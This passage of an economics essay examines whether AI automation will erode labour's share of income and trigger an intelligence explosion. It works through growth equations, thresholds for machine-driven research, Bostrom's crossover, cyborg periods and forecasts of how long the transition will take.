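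If markets are competitive, the share of income that goes to labour or capital equals the percentage by which output rises when the economy gets 1 per cent more of it. On the 2023 figures, 1 per cent more labour would raise output by about 0.58 per cent, and 1 per cent more capital by about 0.42 per cent. This is the comparison that Tyler's experiment with Intel's tools needed, but for small changes and across the whole economy. It doesn't measure the effect of losing all the workers or all the machines.

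These numbers are uncertain because they depend heavily on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which of them machines were doing in each decade. On their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If tasks moved to machines at only half the estimated rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. Jones and Tonetti also included only tasks that existed throughout the period, so the list leaves out kinds of work that people have invented since 1950.

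The income figures are better, but capital includes buildings and land as well as machines. Profits at firms with little competition can also lower labour's share, even if no machine takes over any task. And labour's share can't be used to tell whether a particular worker still matters, because it adds up everyone's pay and could hold steady while typists lose their jobs and surgeons get a raise.

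### If some tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future under three assumptions about the last few tasks. In one version, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3 per cent of tasks always need a person. In the third, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

In the version with the permanent 3 per cent, machines become so productive that their tasks cost almost nothing, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent even though people do almost none of the tasks. Growth eventually slows to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their own tasks. If machines do everything, labour's share goes to zero and growth explodes. In the third version, labour keeps a little under two-thirds of income while growth speeds up.

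If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, all three versions look the same for the next 75 years, with growth rising only from about 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Jones and Tonetti then assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The infinite income means only that nothing in the model limits growth once no task needs people, whereas a real economy would still run short of something.

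In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor puts their fastest path at 13 per cent growth by 2040. He expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. He also disagrees about how far weak links will hold growth back.

The case for permanent human tasks rests on examples. Jones and Tonetti expect that, for at least several decades, people will still help elderly patients with dementia through confused nights, rewire renovated buildings and run kindergarten classes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that in research, computers can invert matrices quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Licklider would have recognised this division of labour, but it describes what computers do now, and a machine might also learn to choose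 hypotheses. The strange ending also requires some tasks to stay human forever, which a forecast of at least several decades does not establish.

### If no task needs people

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He discloses in the paper that he sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

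Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all of the bottleneck work. People could specialise in some of it and trade with the machines, as two countries do when each makes what it is relatively good at, but this arrangement wouldn't last because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing. If only people produced energy, for example, the rest of the economy would outgrow its energy supply, and it would become more and more worthwhile to use machines to produce energy too.

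Once machines can do a job, its wage can't exceed the cost of having machines do it. If the computing power needed to replace a nurse costs 60 dollars an hour, no hospital has to pay her more than that. But her wage doesn't fall to zero either, because her work frees computing power for other uses. Restrepo concludes that wages are on average higher than before. Labour's share of income still approaches zero, because the economy grows with its computing power and wages don't.

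His formula for the largest share of income that labour can receive is H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to replace everybody's work and Q is the computing power the economy has. If the two are equal, labour gets at most half of income. If Q grows to 99 times H, labour gets at most 1 per cent, although nobody's wage has to fall.

By Restrepo's own figures, this still seems some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the lowest figure he uses for replacing one person's work is 10¹⁵. Replacing the work of eight billion people would then take about 8,000 times the capacity he counts. His figures also show that capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. If that pace continues, computers will match people in a little over twenty years, or later if replacing a person takes more computing than his lowest figure. This is a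 very rough guide, since both figures are uncertain and raw computing power is useless without programs that can do the work.

His result also implies that how much people matter doesn't depend on how many tasks they do. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that growth may not depend on many of the jobs people do now, and that firms may never automate them. The computing power would be worth more elsewhere, so people could go on doing a large share of the tasks while receiving almost none of the income. In the simulation where 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, people receive almost all of the income even though they do almost none of the tasks, so we can't tell which of these futures we are heading for by counting tasks.

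The mathematics of the two papers agrees more than their conclusions suggest. When Jones and Tonetti let machines do everything, they also find that labour's share goes to zero. The papers disagree about whether any essential task will always need a person, and neither proves an answer. Restrepo considers therapy and medical care, where people may prefer a human. He argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of one, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because a machine made it. His argument seems right for diagnosis, but I find it less convincing for company or comfort, where being with a person may be what somebody wants. Even then, such work would keep labour's share from going to zero only if the economy could not keep growing without more of it, and Restrepo would probably call it supplementary.

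As machines do more of the work, the remaining human work becomes more important, as long as it is essential and no machine can do it for less. It stops being important once a machine can do it for less or people find a way to do without it. So Tyler is right about the outcome if machines can eventually do everything, but wrong to expect people to matter steadily less on the way there. Labour's share of income also gives little early indication of the outcome. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, it barely changes for decades, whether people end up with all of the income or none of it.

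## Does the past growth trend already include machines helping to build machines?

Tyler and Yudkowsky's dispute over Moore's law goes back to a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil of how much computing power 1,000 dollars would buy. The graph continued the same trend past the point where the computer was as powerful as a human brain, until it was a billion times as powerful. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why a trend set by human engineers should stay the same once machine minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going.

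Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains why he disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted the paper after an earlier debate between the two. In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law depends on engineers' work rather than on the passage of time. Chips get harder to improve as they get better, and engineers overcome the difficulty by thinking, running experiments and building tools. Faster engineers should therefore speed up Moore's law.

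Yudkowsky illustrated this with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the engineers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half. If this continued, the doubling times would add up to 36 months, at which point computers would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he thought research would go substantially faster if researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking. Kurzweil's trend could only stay the same if chips became harder to make at the same rate that machines became better at making them, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should.

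Tyler objected that better education, software and computers had been speeding up the engineers all along. In *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he also credited better culture with the Flynn effect, the long rise in average scores on intelligence tests. A reader replied that the Flynn effect had too many other possible causes to count as evidence.

Another reader restated Tyler's argument more clearly, and Tyler agreed with the summary. It said that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, so Moore's law already included the speed-up, and there was no reason to expect progress to rise above the trend. But the first reader wanted an equation. He asked Tyler to change one of the basic growth models so that culture and machines altered Yudkowsky's conclusion, which he thought should take only a few new terms. Tyler replied that this sounded like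 a lot of work and referred him to other essays, and the reader gave up.

The request was fair, because Yudkowsky had himself asked each side to write down its assumptions as growth curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He had also listed programs that help design processors among the engineers' inventions, so he hadn't forgotten them. Both men accepted that machines help to build machines, but they disagreed about how this affects the rate of growth, which is hard to settle without an equation.

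### The equation Tyler didn't give

Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research input. Suppose that each year's new technology is

c × R^λ × A^φ

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and it is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the research input raises the yearly amount of new technology by 68 per cent.

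The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If φ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises the yearly amount of new technology by 41 per cent. That amount would have to double for technology to keep growing by the same percentage each year, so in this sense ideas get harder to find.

Now let people and machines do the research together:

R = L^(1−m) × A^m

Here L is the number of researchers, which grows at a rate n, and m is the machine share. The share is measured by its effect on research, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises research input by m per cent. Technology therefore helps in two ways, as knowledge that researchers build on and as machines that do some of their work. Combining the two formulas and dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

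c × L^(λ(1−m)) × A^(φ + λm − 1)

Growth is steady when the gain from hiring more researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens at a rate of

λ(1−m)n / (1 − φ − λm)

Charles Jones introduced the version without machines in 1995, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same steady rate when m is zero. The table uses invented but reasonable values, with λ at 0.75, φ at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing by 4 per cent a year.

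| Machine share (m) | Steady growth of technology per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.65 | 84% |
| 2/3 or more | no steady rate |

If the machine share stays at 0.5, technology eventually grows by 12 per cent a year, twice as fast as it would without machines. Machines help to improve machines throughout, but growth is still ordinary exponential growth. Extending that trend already includes the machines' help, so Tyler is right if the machine share is constant.

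But Tyler also expects the machine share to rise, in which case the old trend underestimates future progress. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the steady rate, even though the engineers' brains, the number of engineers and the difficulty of finding ideas all follow the same rules as before. Yudkowsky is right that progress should speed up in this case.

An increase in the machine share also adds much more to growth when the share is already high. Going from 0 to 0.2 adds less than one percentage point to growth, while going from 0.6 to 0.65 adds 60 percentage points. At two-thirds, better machines fully offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Above that, progress would keep speeding up even if nobody hired another researcher. A machine share that rises by one percentage point a year will cross this threshold at the same steady pace.

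In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding argues, much as Tyler does, that machines have helped design machines and that this has so far led to continued growth without an abrupt explosion. That is true, but it is weak evidence about the future, because below the threshold we should expect continued growth whether or not an explosion comes later.

Growth would still change slowly at the threshold, which gives Tyler some support. If growth were 6 per cent when the machine share reached two-thirds, and the share then stopped rising, growth a year later would be about 6.06 per cent. Even if machines took over all the research, technology growing at 6 per cent would need about 67 years to reach infinity, leaving aside any jump in research when the machines took over. That time depends heavily on the starting speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan,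 Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. With the same exponents, technology that started at that speed would reach infinity in only about two years.

### How past help from machines moves the threshold

Tyler's point about the past also affects the threshold. Suppose technology has grown by 6 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 4 per cent, with λ at 0.75. If machines did none of the research, φ must have been 0.5, and the threshold is 0.67. But if the machine share was already 0.5, some of that growth came from better machines, so ideas must have been harder to find than they looked. φ was then only 0.375, and the threshold is 0.83.

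In general, if the past machine share was m₀ and technology grew steadily at a rate g, the threshold is

m₀ + (1 − m₀) × n/g

Anyone who ignores how machines helped in the past will therefore set the threshold too low and expect acceleration too early. Tyler accused Yudkowsky of making this mistake.

But correcting it doesn't remove the threshold. As long as technology has grown faster than the number of researchers, n/g is below 1, so the threshold is below 1 too, and full automation would cross it. The correction does change how strongly growth accelerates afterwards. If machines had no share in the past, each doubling of technology after full automation would raise the growth rate by about 19 per cent. If their share was already 0.9, each doubling would raise it by less than 2 per cent. So Tyler's argument weakens Yudkowsky's but doesn't refute it.

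### Where the equation can fail

The equation makes three doubtful assumptions: that machines can easily stand in for people, that the exponents stay constant, and that there are no physical limits.

If some research tasks are weak links, plentiful machines can't make up for scarce people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to AI research with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computers to run the AI systems. AI then has to become capable of more of the research tasks and also do each one with less computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. Each task gets less computing power if AI only becomes capable of more tasks, because the same computers have to cover them all.

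Tadepalli finds that progress can explode even if AI never does every task, provided that the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough and efficiency improves fast enough. As AI takes over more tasks, researchers can concentrate on the ones that remain. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the maximum possible research output about sixfold. This model describes the gradual handover better than the simple equation does, because it allows for weak links and still has a threshold. However, the explosion would not happen if some fixed share of essential tasks always needed people.

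Computers for running experiments could also be a weak link, and Tadepalli's model leaves them out. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest AI training runs. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments, but nobody has good data on this.

The exponents could change as well. A few thousand researchers already duplicate some of each other's work, and millions of automated ones might duplicate far more, which would lower λ. The easiest ideas could run out, which would lower φ. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), growing difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. Crossing the threshold might therefore lead to a burst of progress that later fades, and its size would depend on how much room for improvement was left.

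Nothing physical reaches infinity, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the people who use these models don't expect technology to. They think the equations may describe a large part of the rise before some limit takes over. Growth can also keep speeding up without reaching infinity on any date. If yearly progress were proportional to A × log A, for example, technology would grow faster than any exponential but always remain finite.

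Ord also shows that the time it takes to make each new generation of AI matters as much as the size of the improvement. Yudkowsky's doublings add up to 36 months only because each takes half as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first three would take 31.5 months in total, and each later one would take three months. Four doublings a year is extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, which does not become infinite in a finite time. To avoid this limit, AI systems would have to improve without a long training run each time.

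The equation also treats technology as one quantity, without specifying whose it is. The economist Hanson thought this omission was important. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers as tools for making better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. If any team could have set off an explosion by using tools to improve tools, it should have been this one, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

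This suggests that a small group may be below the threshold while the world as a whole is above it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a similar result for AI. If organisations share their improvements, the whole research system can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation would be on its own. Tyler's emphasis on networks is useful here, but it supports an explosion at least as well as a continued trend.

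### Moore's law took more and more researchers

Yudkowsky thought history was evidence against a slow outcome. He argued that if chips got harder to improve so quickly that faster engineers couldn't cause an explosion, then human engineers should not have been able to achieve exponential growth.

That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it had grown. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So growth can stay exponential even as ideas get much harder to find. In principle, hiring alone could have kept Moore's law going for decades, and progress could still have slowed after full automation.

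The numbers for chips don't fit that account well. Chip density doubled every two years, or 20 times over four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of chip density. Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern at Intel, where spending on research and factories grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power. If engineers could run on their own chips and nothing else held them back, a ratio of five to one would put them far beyond the threshold. The history still favours Yudkowsky's view, although he argued from it too quickly.

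The ratio probably overstates what extra engineers could do alone. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by the money spent on it, which includes equipment as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower. Engineers also have to wait for factories. And Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. By Yudkowsky's own account, the similar trend in how fast processors carry out sequential steps ended in 2004. Since then, better chips would have let more simulated engineers work in parallel, but each engineer's thinking would not have kept speeding up at the old rate. The duplication that λ measures would then matter much more.

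### Estimates for AI software

Most of the recent research is about software, because an AI company can use a better program right away but may wait years for a new chip factory. Researchers usually summarise the exponents in one number, r = λ / (1 − φ). After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The threshold machine share in the simple equation is 1/r, so r = 1.5 gives the two-thirds in the example.

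*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that full automation alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one. This contradicts Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The paper cites Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) for evidence that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration unless better AI also adds to the research effort. On this evidence, software ideas get harder to find too, and any explosion would have to come from the growing supply of machine researchers.

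Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would put the threshold machine share between 0.53 and 0.83. But the 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1. The estimates favour acceleration but are far from proving it.

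Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation relies on an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months.

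The starting speed is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues write that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling about every nine months, half the speed that Chan and colleagues assume, and it would double the time estimated in both calculations. But Chan and colleagues' calculation may also overestimate the time, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the boost from the new AI researchers. They estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems.

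Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are weak. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. The estimates also rely on how cheaply companies can train a system, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply they can run one. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Both would make the true return higher than estimated.

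Tyler's correction applies here too. Researchers wrote those papers using computers and software that improved throughout the period, and counting authors leaves this help out. If r is estimated at 1.5 without counting the machines' contribution, it falls to 1.2 when their past share is set at 0.5. The correction cannot lower an estimate from above 1 to below 1, but it weakens the expected acceleration.

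Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency and to capability separately, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion happens in 49 per cent of simulations that draw values from the uncertainty in the data. Almost half of the uncertainty about whether it happens comes from the rate at which efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest.

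The capability estimate depends on an assumption about how many very long tasks AI research contains, and the model leaves out delays from training and experiments, so the 49 per cent shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The model does show how much the answer depends on efficiency, which hardly came up in the 2013 dispute. An AI system that can do nearly every research task may not set off an explosion if it takes too much computing power to run.

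Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far AI research is from the threshold now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. On their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision. At 9 per cent, AI makes research faster, but not by enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. They say the figure has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

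## Is it useful to divide development into a human phase and a machine phase?

In the growth equations, growth changes as the machine share rises, with no point where a human phase ends and a machine phase begins. But people often find it useful to divide gradual changes into stages. "Day" and "night" are precise enough for planning a shift rota, even though dusk has no exact end, but they are less helpful to a driver deciding when to turn on the headlights.

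Dividing development into two phases is useful if development behaves differently before and after the change, and if the change is short compared with the phases. The division is a bad model for anyone who, like the driver, wants to know about the change itself. Tyler's complaint that the model is crude is therefore not enough to reject it. We also need to know how long the handover from people to machines will last and what we want the model for.

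### Bostrom's crossover

The best-known version of the phase view is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which begins with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If two equally good teams work on two programs and one program improves half as fast, that program has twice the recalcitrance.

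The effort to improve an AI system can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. At the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. Before then, improving the system mostly gives people a better product. Afterwards, it also makes the system much better at design work, so each improvement noticeably speeds up the next.

Bostrom's comparison is more careful than Good's argument, which compared the machine with one person at a time. Bostrom compares the machine's contribution to its own improvement with that of everyone else who works to improve it. His human baseline is also an adult with the information and tools available in a rich country in 2014, so it includes people's use of machines.

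Both of Bostrom's phases begin only after a machine reaches this baseline. In the first phase, people still supply most of the effort, and probably more than before, because a promising machine attracts money and researchers. In the second, the machine supplies most of the effort. Tyler's processor example doesn't contradict this, because Bostrom doesn't claim that people designed everything alone until then.

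An ordinary company is a long way from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the company makes its next improvements about 0.05 per cent faster. Google would have to improve most of the things its employees rely on before anyone noticed the feedback. This helps explain why people could use tools to make better tools for so long without setting off an explosion.

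### A gradual crossover

In Bostrom's numerical example, people put a constant amount of effort into improving a system, and its capability doubles every 18 months. This requires the system to become easier to improve as it gets better. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the people's, which doubles the total effort, and the next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months. The system becomes a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover, and its capability would reach infinity at 18 months if no physical limit stopped it.

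The example leaves out whatever the system contributed before the crossover. We can include that contribution by assuming that the system's effort was always proportional to its capability.

| System's share of the effort when the doubling starts | Time the doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 6% | 16.5 months |
| 11% | 15.3 months |
| 20% | 13.3 months |
| 33% | 10.5 months |
| 50% (the crossover) | 7.5 months |
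| 67% | 4.7 months |
| 80% | 2.7 months |
| 89% | 1.5 months |

The crossover is only the point where the system's share passes 50 per cent, and progress has been speeding up for years by then. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay comparing sudden and gradual versions of the argument, finds two breaks in the rate of progress in Bostrom's account, one at the human baseline and one at the crossover. It proposes a smooth curve instead, because AI that can speed up research a little will probably come before AI that can speed it up a great deal. Bostrom's own equation also gives a smooth curve when it includes the system's early help.

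With these numbers, the system's share of the effort takes about four years and nine months to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and about three and a half of those years come before the crossover. Tyler could fairly call this a gradual handover. But the system's doubling time falls from a year and a half to weeks, and someone comparing only the two ends could leave out the middle without losing much.

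The assumption of constant effort makes progress look easier than it has been, because keeping pace with Moore's law has required more and more researchers. Under a more realistic assumption, the doubling times would still get shorter, but more slowly.

### If improvement keeps getting harder

Benthall (2017) shows in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that the explosion disappears if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. Suppose a system becomes twice as capable and does twice as much research, but each improvement now takes twice as much work. It then improves by the same amount each month as before. The machine could still reach the crossover and supply nearly all of the effort. The human and machine phases would then differ in who did the work, but progress would continue at the same pace.

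Bostrom discusses diminishing returns at some length, and argues that a take-off could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough. Benthall is therefore wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. They disagree about how fast it rises, which neither of them measured.

Benthall also argues that a system can improve itself only to a limited extent by rewriting its own code. Prediction is an important part of intelligence, and a system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. But accuracy has an upper limit, hardware limits speed, and the system has no sensible way to correct its assumptions without evidence. Further improvement has to come from data, which the system must get from the outside world.

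This is a convincing argument that self-improvement has limits, but it gives little indication of how far away they are. A system could become a thousand times more capable in ten doublings and then stop improving, and most people would still call this an intelligence explosion. The argument does show that a machine phase would depend on more than the machines' own thinking. The machines would also need experiments, chips and electricity, all of which people might still control.

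Bostrom expected low recalcitrance around the human level partly because a company could buy more computers for a promising system, and partly because the system could read. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read.

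Later events have supported this objection. Developers trained language models on much of the internet years before the models were good at research, and spent enormous sums on computers in the meantime. Machines therefore made the gains from more data and hardware before they reached the human level, so those gains are no longer available to cause a sudden jump there. That makes the mixed period, when people and AI together outperform either alone, more important than Bostrom's account suggests.

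Newer versions of the phase view usually put the boundary at the full automation of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems that can do all of this research could produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It also warns that a shortage of computers for experiments and long training runs could be obstacles.

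Another Forethought paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens if AI can automate improvements in software, then chip technology, then chip production. It argues that progress would more likely than not accelerate once AI automates software, alone or together with chip technology, and would very likely accelerate eventually if AI also automates chip production. Software development could therefore enter a machine phase while people were still building the chip factories, so a single date might not separate the two phases even within AI development.

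### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) keeps the human and machine phases but adds a mixed phase between them, much like Licklider's interim, and dates the phases separately for each field. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add almost nothing or make the results worse.

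By their account, global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades by 2023, and programming, visual art and trading had arguably entered one. They considered high-level organisational decisions to be still in the human period, along with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. They thought some fields might go straight from the human period to the AI period, and others might never reach the AI period.

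This model avoids most of Tyler's criticisms. It treats people and machines as a working system and lets machines overtake people in one field at a time, as he does. It also helps with questions that we can't answer by dividing development into two phases. Kulveit and Hadshar think the cyborg periods could decide how the whole transition turns out, because people will have more power than before and will still be able to change course. The order of the fields matters too, because governments may have a better chance of controlling what follows if AI helps them cooperate before it speeds up AI research.

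Deciding which period a field is in still requires a test. A reader commenting on *Cyborg Periods* suggested imagining a $1,000 project budget. The field is in the human period if the best plan spends all of it on people, in the AI period if the best plan spends all of it on AI, and in the cyborg period if the best plan pays for both and would still do so after a tenfold change in the price of either.

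By this test, the translation agency that pays 400 dollars for a person and one dollar for software would probably be in the cyborg period. It would keep the software even if it cost ten dollars, because it translates 90 pages in a minute. It might also keep the translator at 4,000 dollars if the client had no other way to get a legal text translated. But if new software could handle legal text, the agency could go straight into the AI period, so a mixed period can end suddenly even after lasting a long time.

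Adding a person might make a team worse, even if the machine can ignore bad advice. The person's advice might be much worse than the machine's in 99.9 per cent of cases, and the team might have no reliable way to spot the exceptions. The person could also slow the team down. If the machine finishes a job in a minute and a person needs a day to comment on it, the comments would have to be very good to justify the wait.

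*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* also describes the present as a "cyborg era". It discusses the argument that people will still have a role as long as adding a person improves on what AI does alone. The essay mostly accepts this as a description of many jobs today, but it focuses more on how many jobs there will be, how well they will pay and who will own the machines. A firm that cut its staff from a thousand people to one would still count as part of the cyborg era if that person improved slightly on what AI did alone.

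Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, expects the cyborg era to last until AI is so superior that people get in the way, computing power is abundant, and nobody wants anything specifically from a human. Those conditions are demanding, and most people could stop mattering to production long before all three are met.

### A three-year and a thirty-year transition

Suppose technology grows by 3 per cent a year in the human phase and 30 per cent a year in the machine phase, with the rate rising steadily in between. A two-phase model replaces this rise with a sudden switch halfway through the transition.

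If the transition takes three years, the model's error is largest at the halfway point, when technology is about 11 per cent more advanced than the model predicts because the model leaves out the acceleration so far. Over the second half, the model's growth rate is too high, and by the end the two errors cancel out. The approximation is good enough for most purposes, especially if the human phase lasted for centuries.

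If the transition takes thirty years, technology at the halfway point is about 2.8 times as advanced as the model predicts. Someone who started work at 25 when the transition began would be 55 when it ended, and neither phase would describe that person's career well.

The date of the switch matters even more. Many people imagine that the machine phase begins when the last people leave the process. If the model puts the switch there, at the end of the transition, technology by then is 1.5 times as advanced as the model predicts in the three-year case, and about 57 times in the thirty-year case. Tyler's criticism is strongest against this version of the phase view, because that version assumes that nothing changes until machines do everything.

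Ignoring a short transition can be risky too. If a government needs four years to pass a law on who must check the work of AI systems, a three-year transition will end before the law exists. The two-phase model predicts the level of technology well here, but it doesn't help the government decide what to do during those three years.

### How long forecasters expect the transition to take

Forecasts of the transition's length range from minutes to decades, partly because forecasters measure different things. Bostrom measured from when a machine matched one person to when it far exceeded all of humanity together. He thought this would more likely take minutes, days, months or years than decades, though he didn't rule out a slow transition.

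In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson used a model of computing power and AI progress to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it. He estimated that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. He was estimating what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to use it. His estimates excluded physical work such as plumbing.

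Krier expects the cyborg era to last ten to twenty years from the mid-2020s. That estimate includes the time needed to build robots, adapt products to local laws and reorganise companies around AI.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A machine matches one person | It far exceeds humanity | Probably minutes to years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do 20% of cognitive work by value | AI can do all of it | About 3 years |
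| Krier | Mid-2020s | People no longer add anything | 10 to 20 years |
| Forethought | AI can do all AI research | Far more advanced AI | Possibly months |

These forecasts could all be right. AI might go from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in three years and improve enormously within months of taking over AI research, while hospitals and building firms went on employing people for another decade. Two phases might then be a good approximation for AI research, but for the whole economy they would leave out the many years in which people and machines both worked.

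None of these forecasters had seen a comparable transition, so they all relied heavily on models or judgment. Economists who treat some human tasks as weak links would expect an even longer transition.

### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

A forecast of several years assumes that the change will be gradual enough to watch. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that it would be in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in their 2021 discussion.

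Christiano argued that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much, so the better one would arrive in a world that was already changing very quickly. He made this testable by predicting that the world economy would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent a doubling takes more than twenty years.

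Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have most of the impact. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so, but it produced hardly any power.

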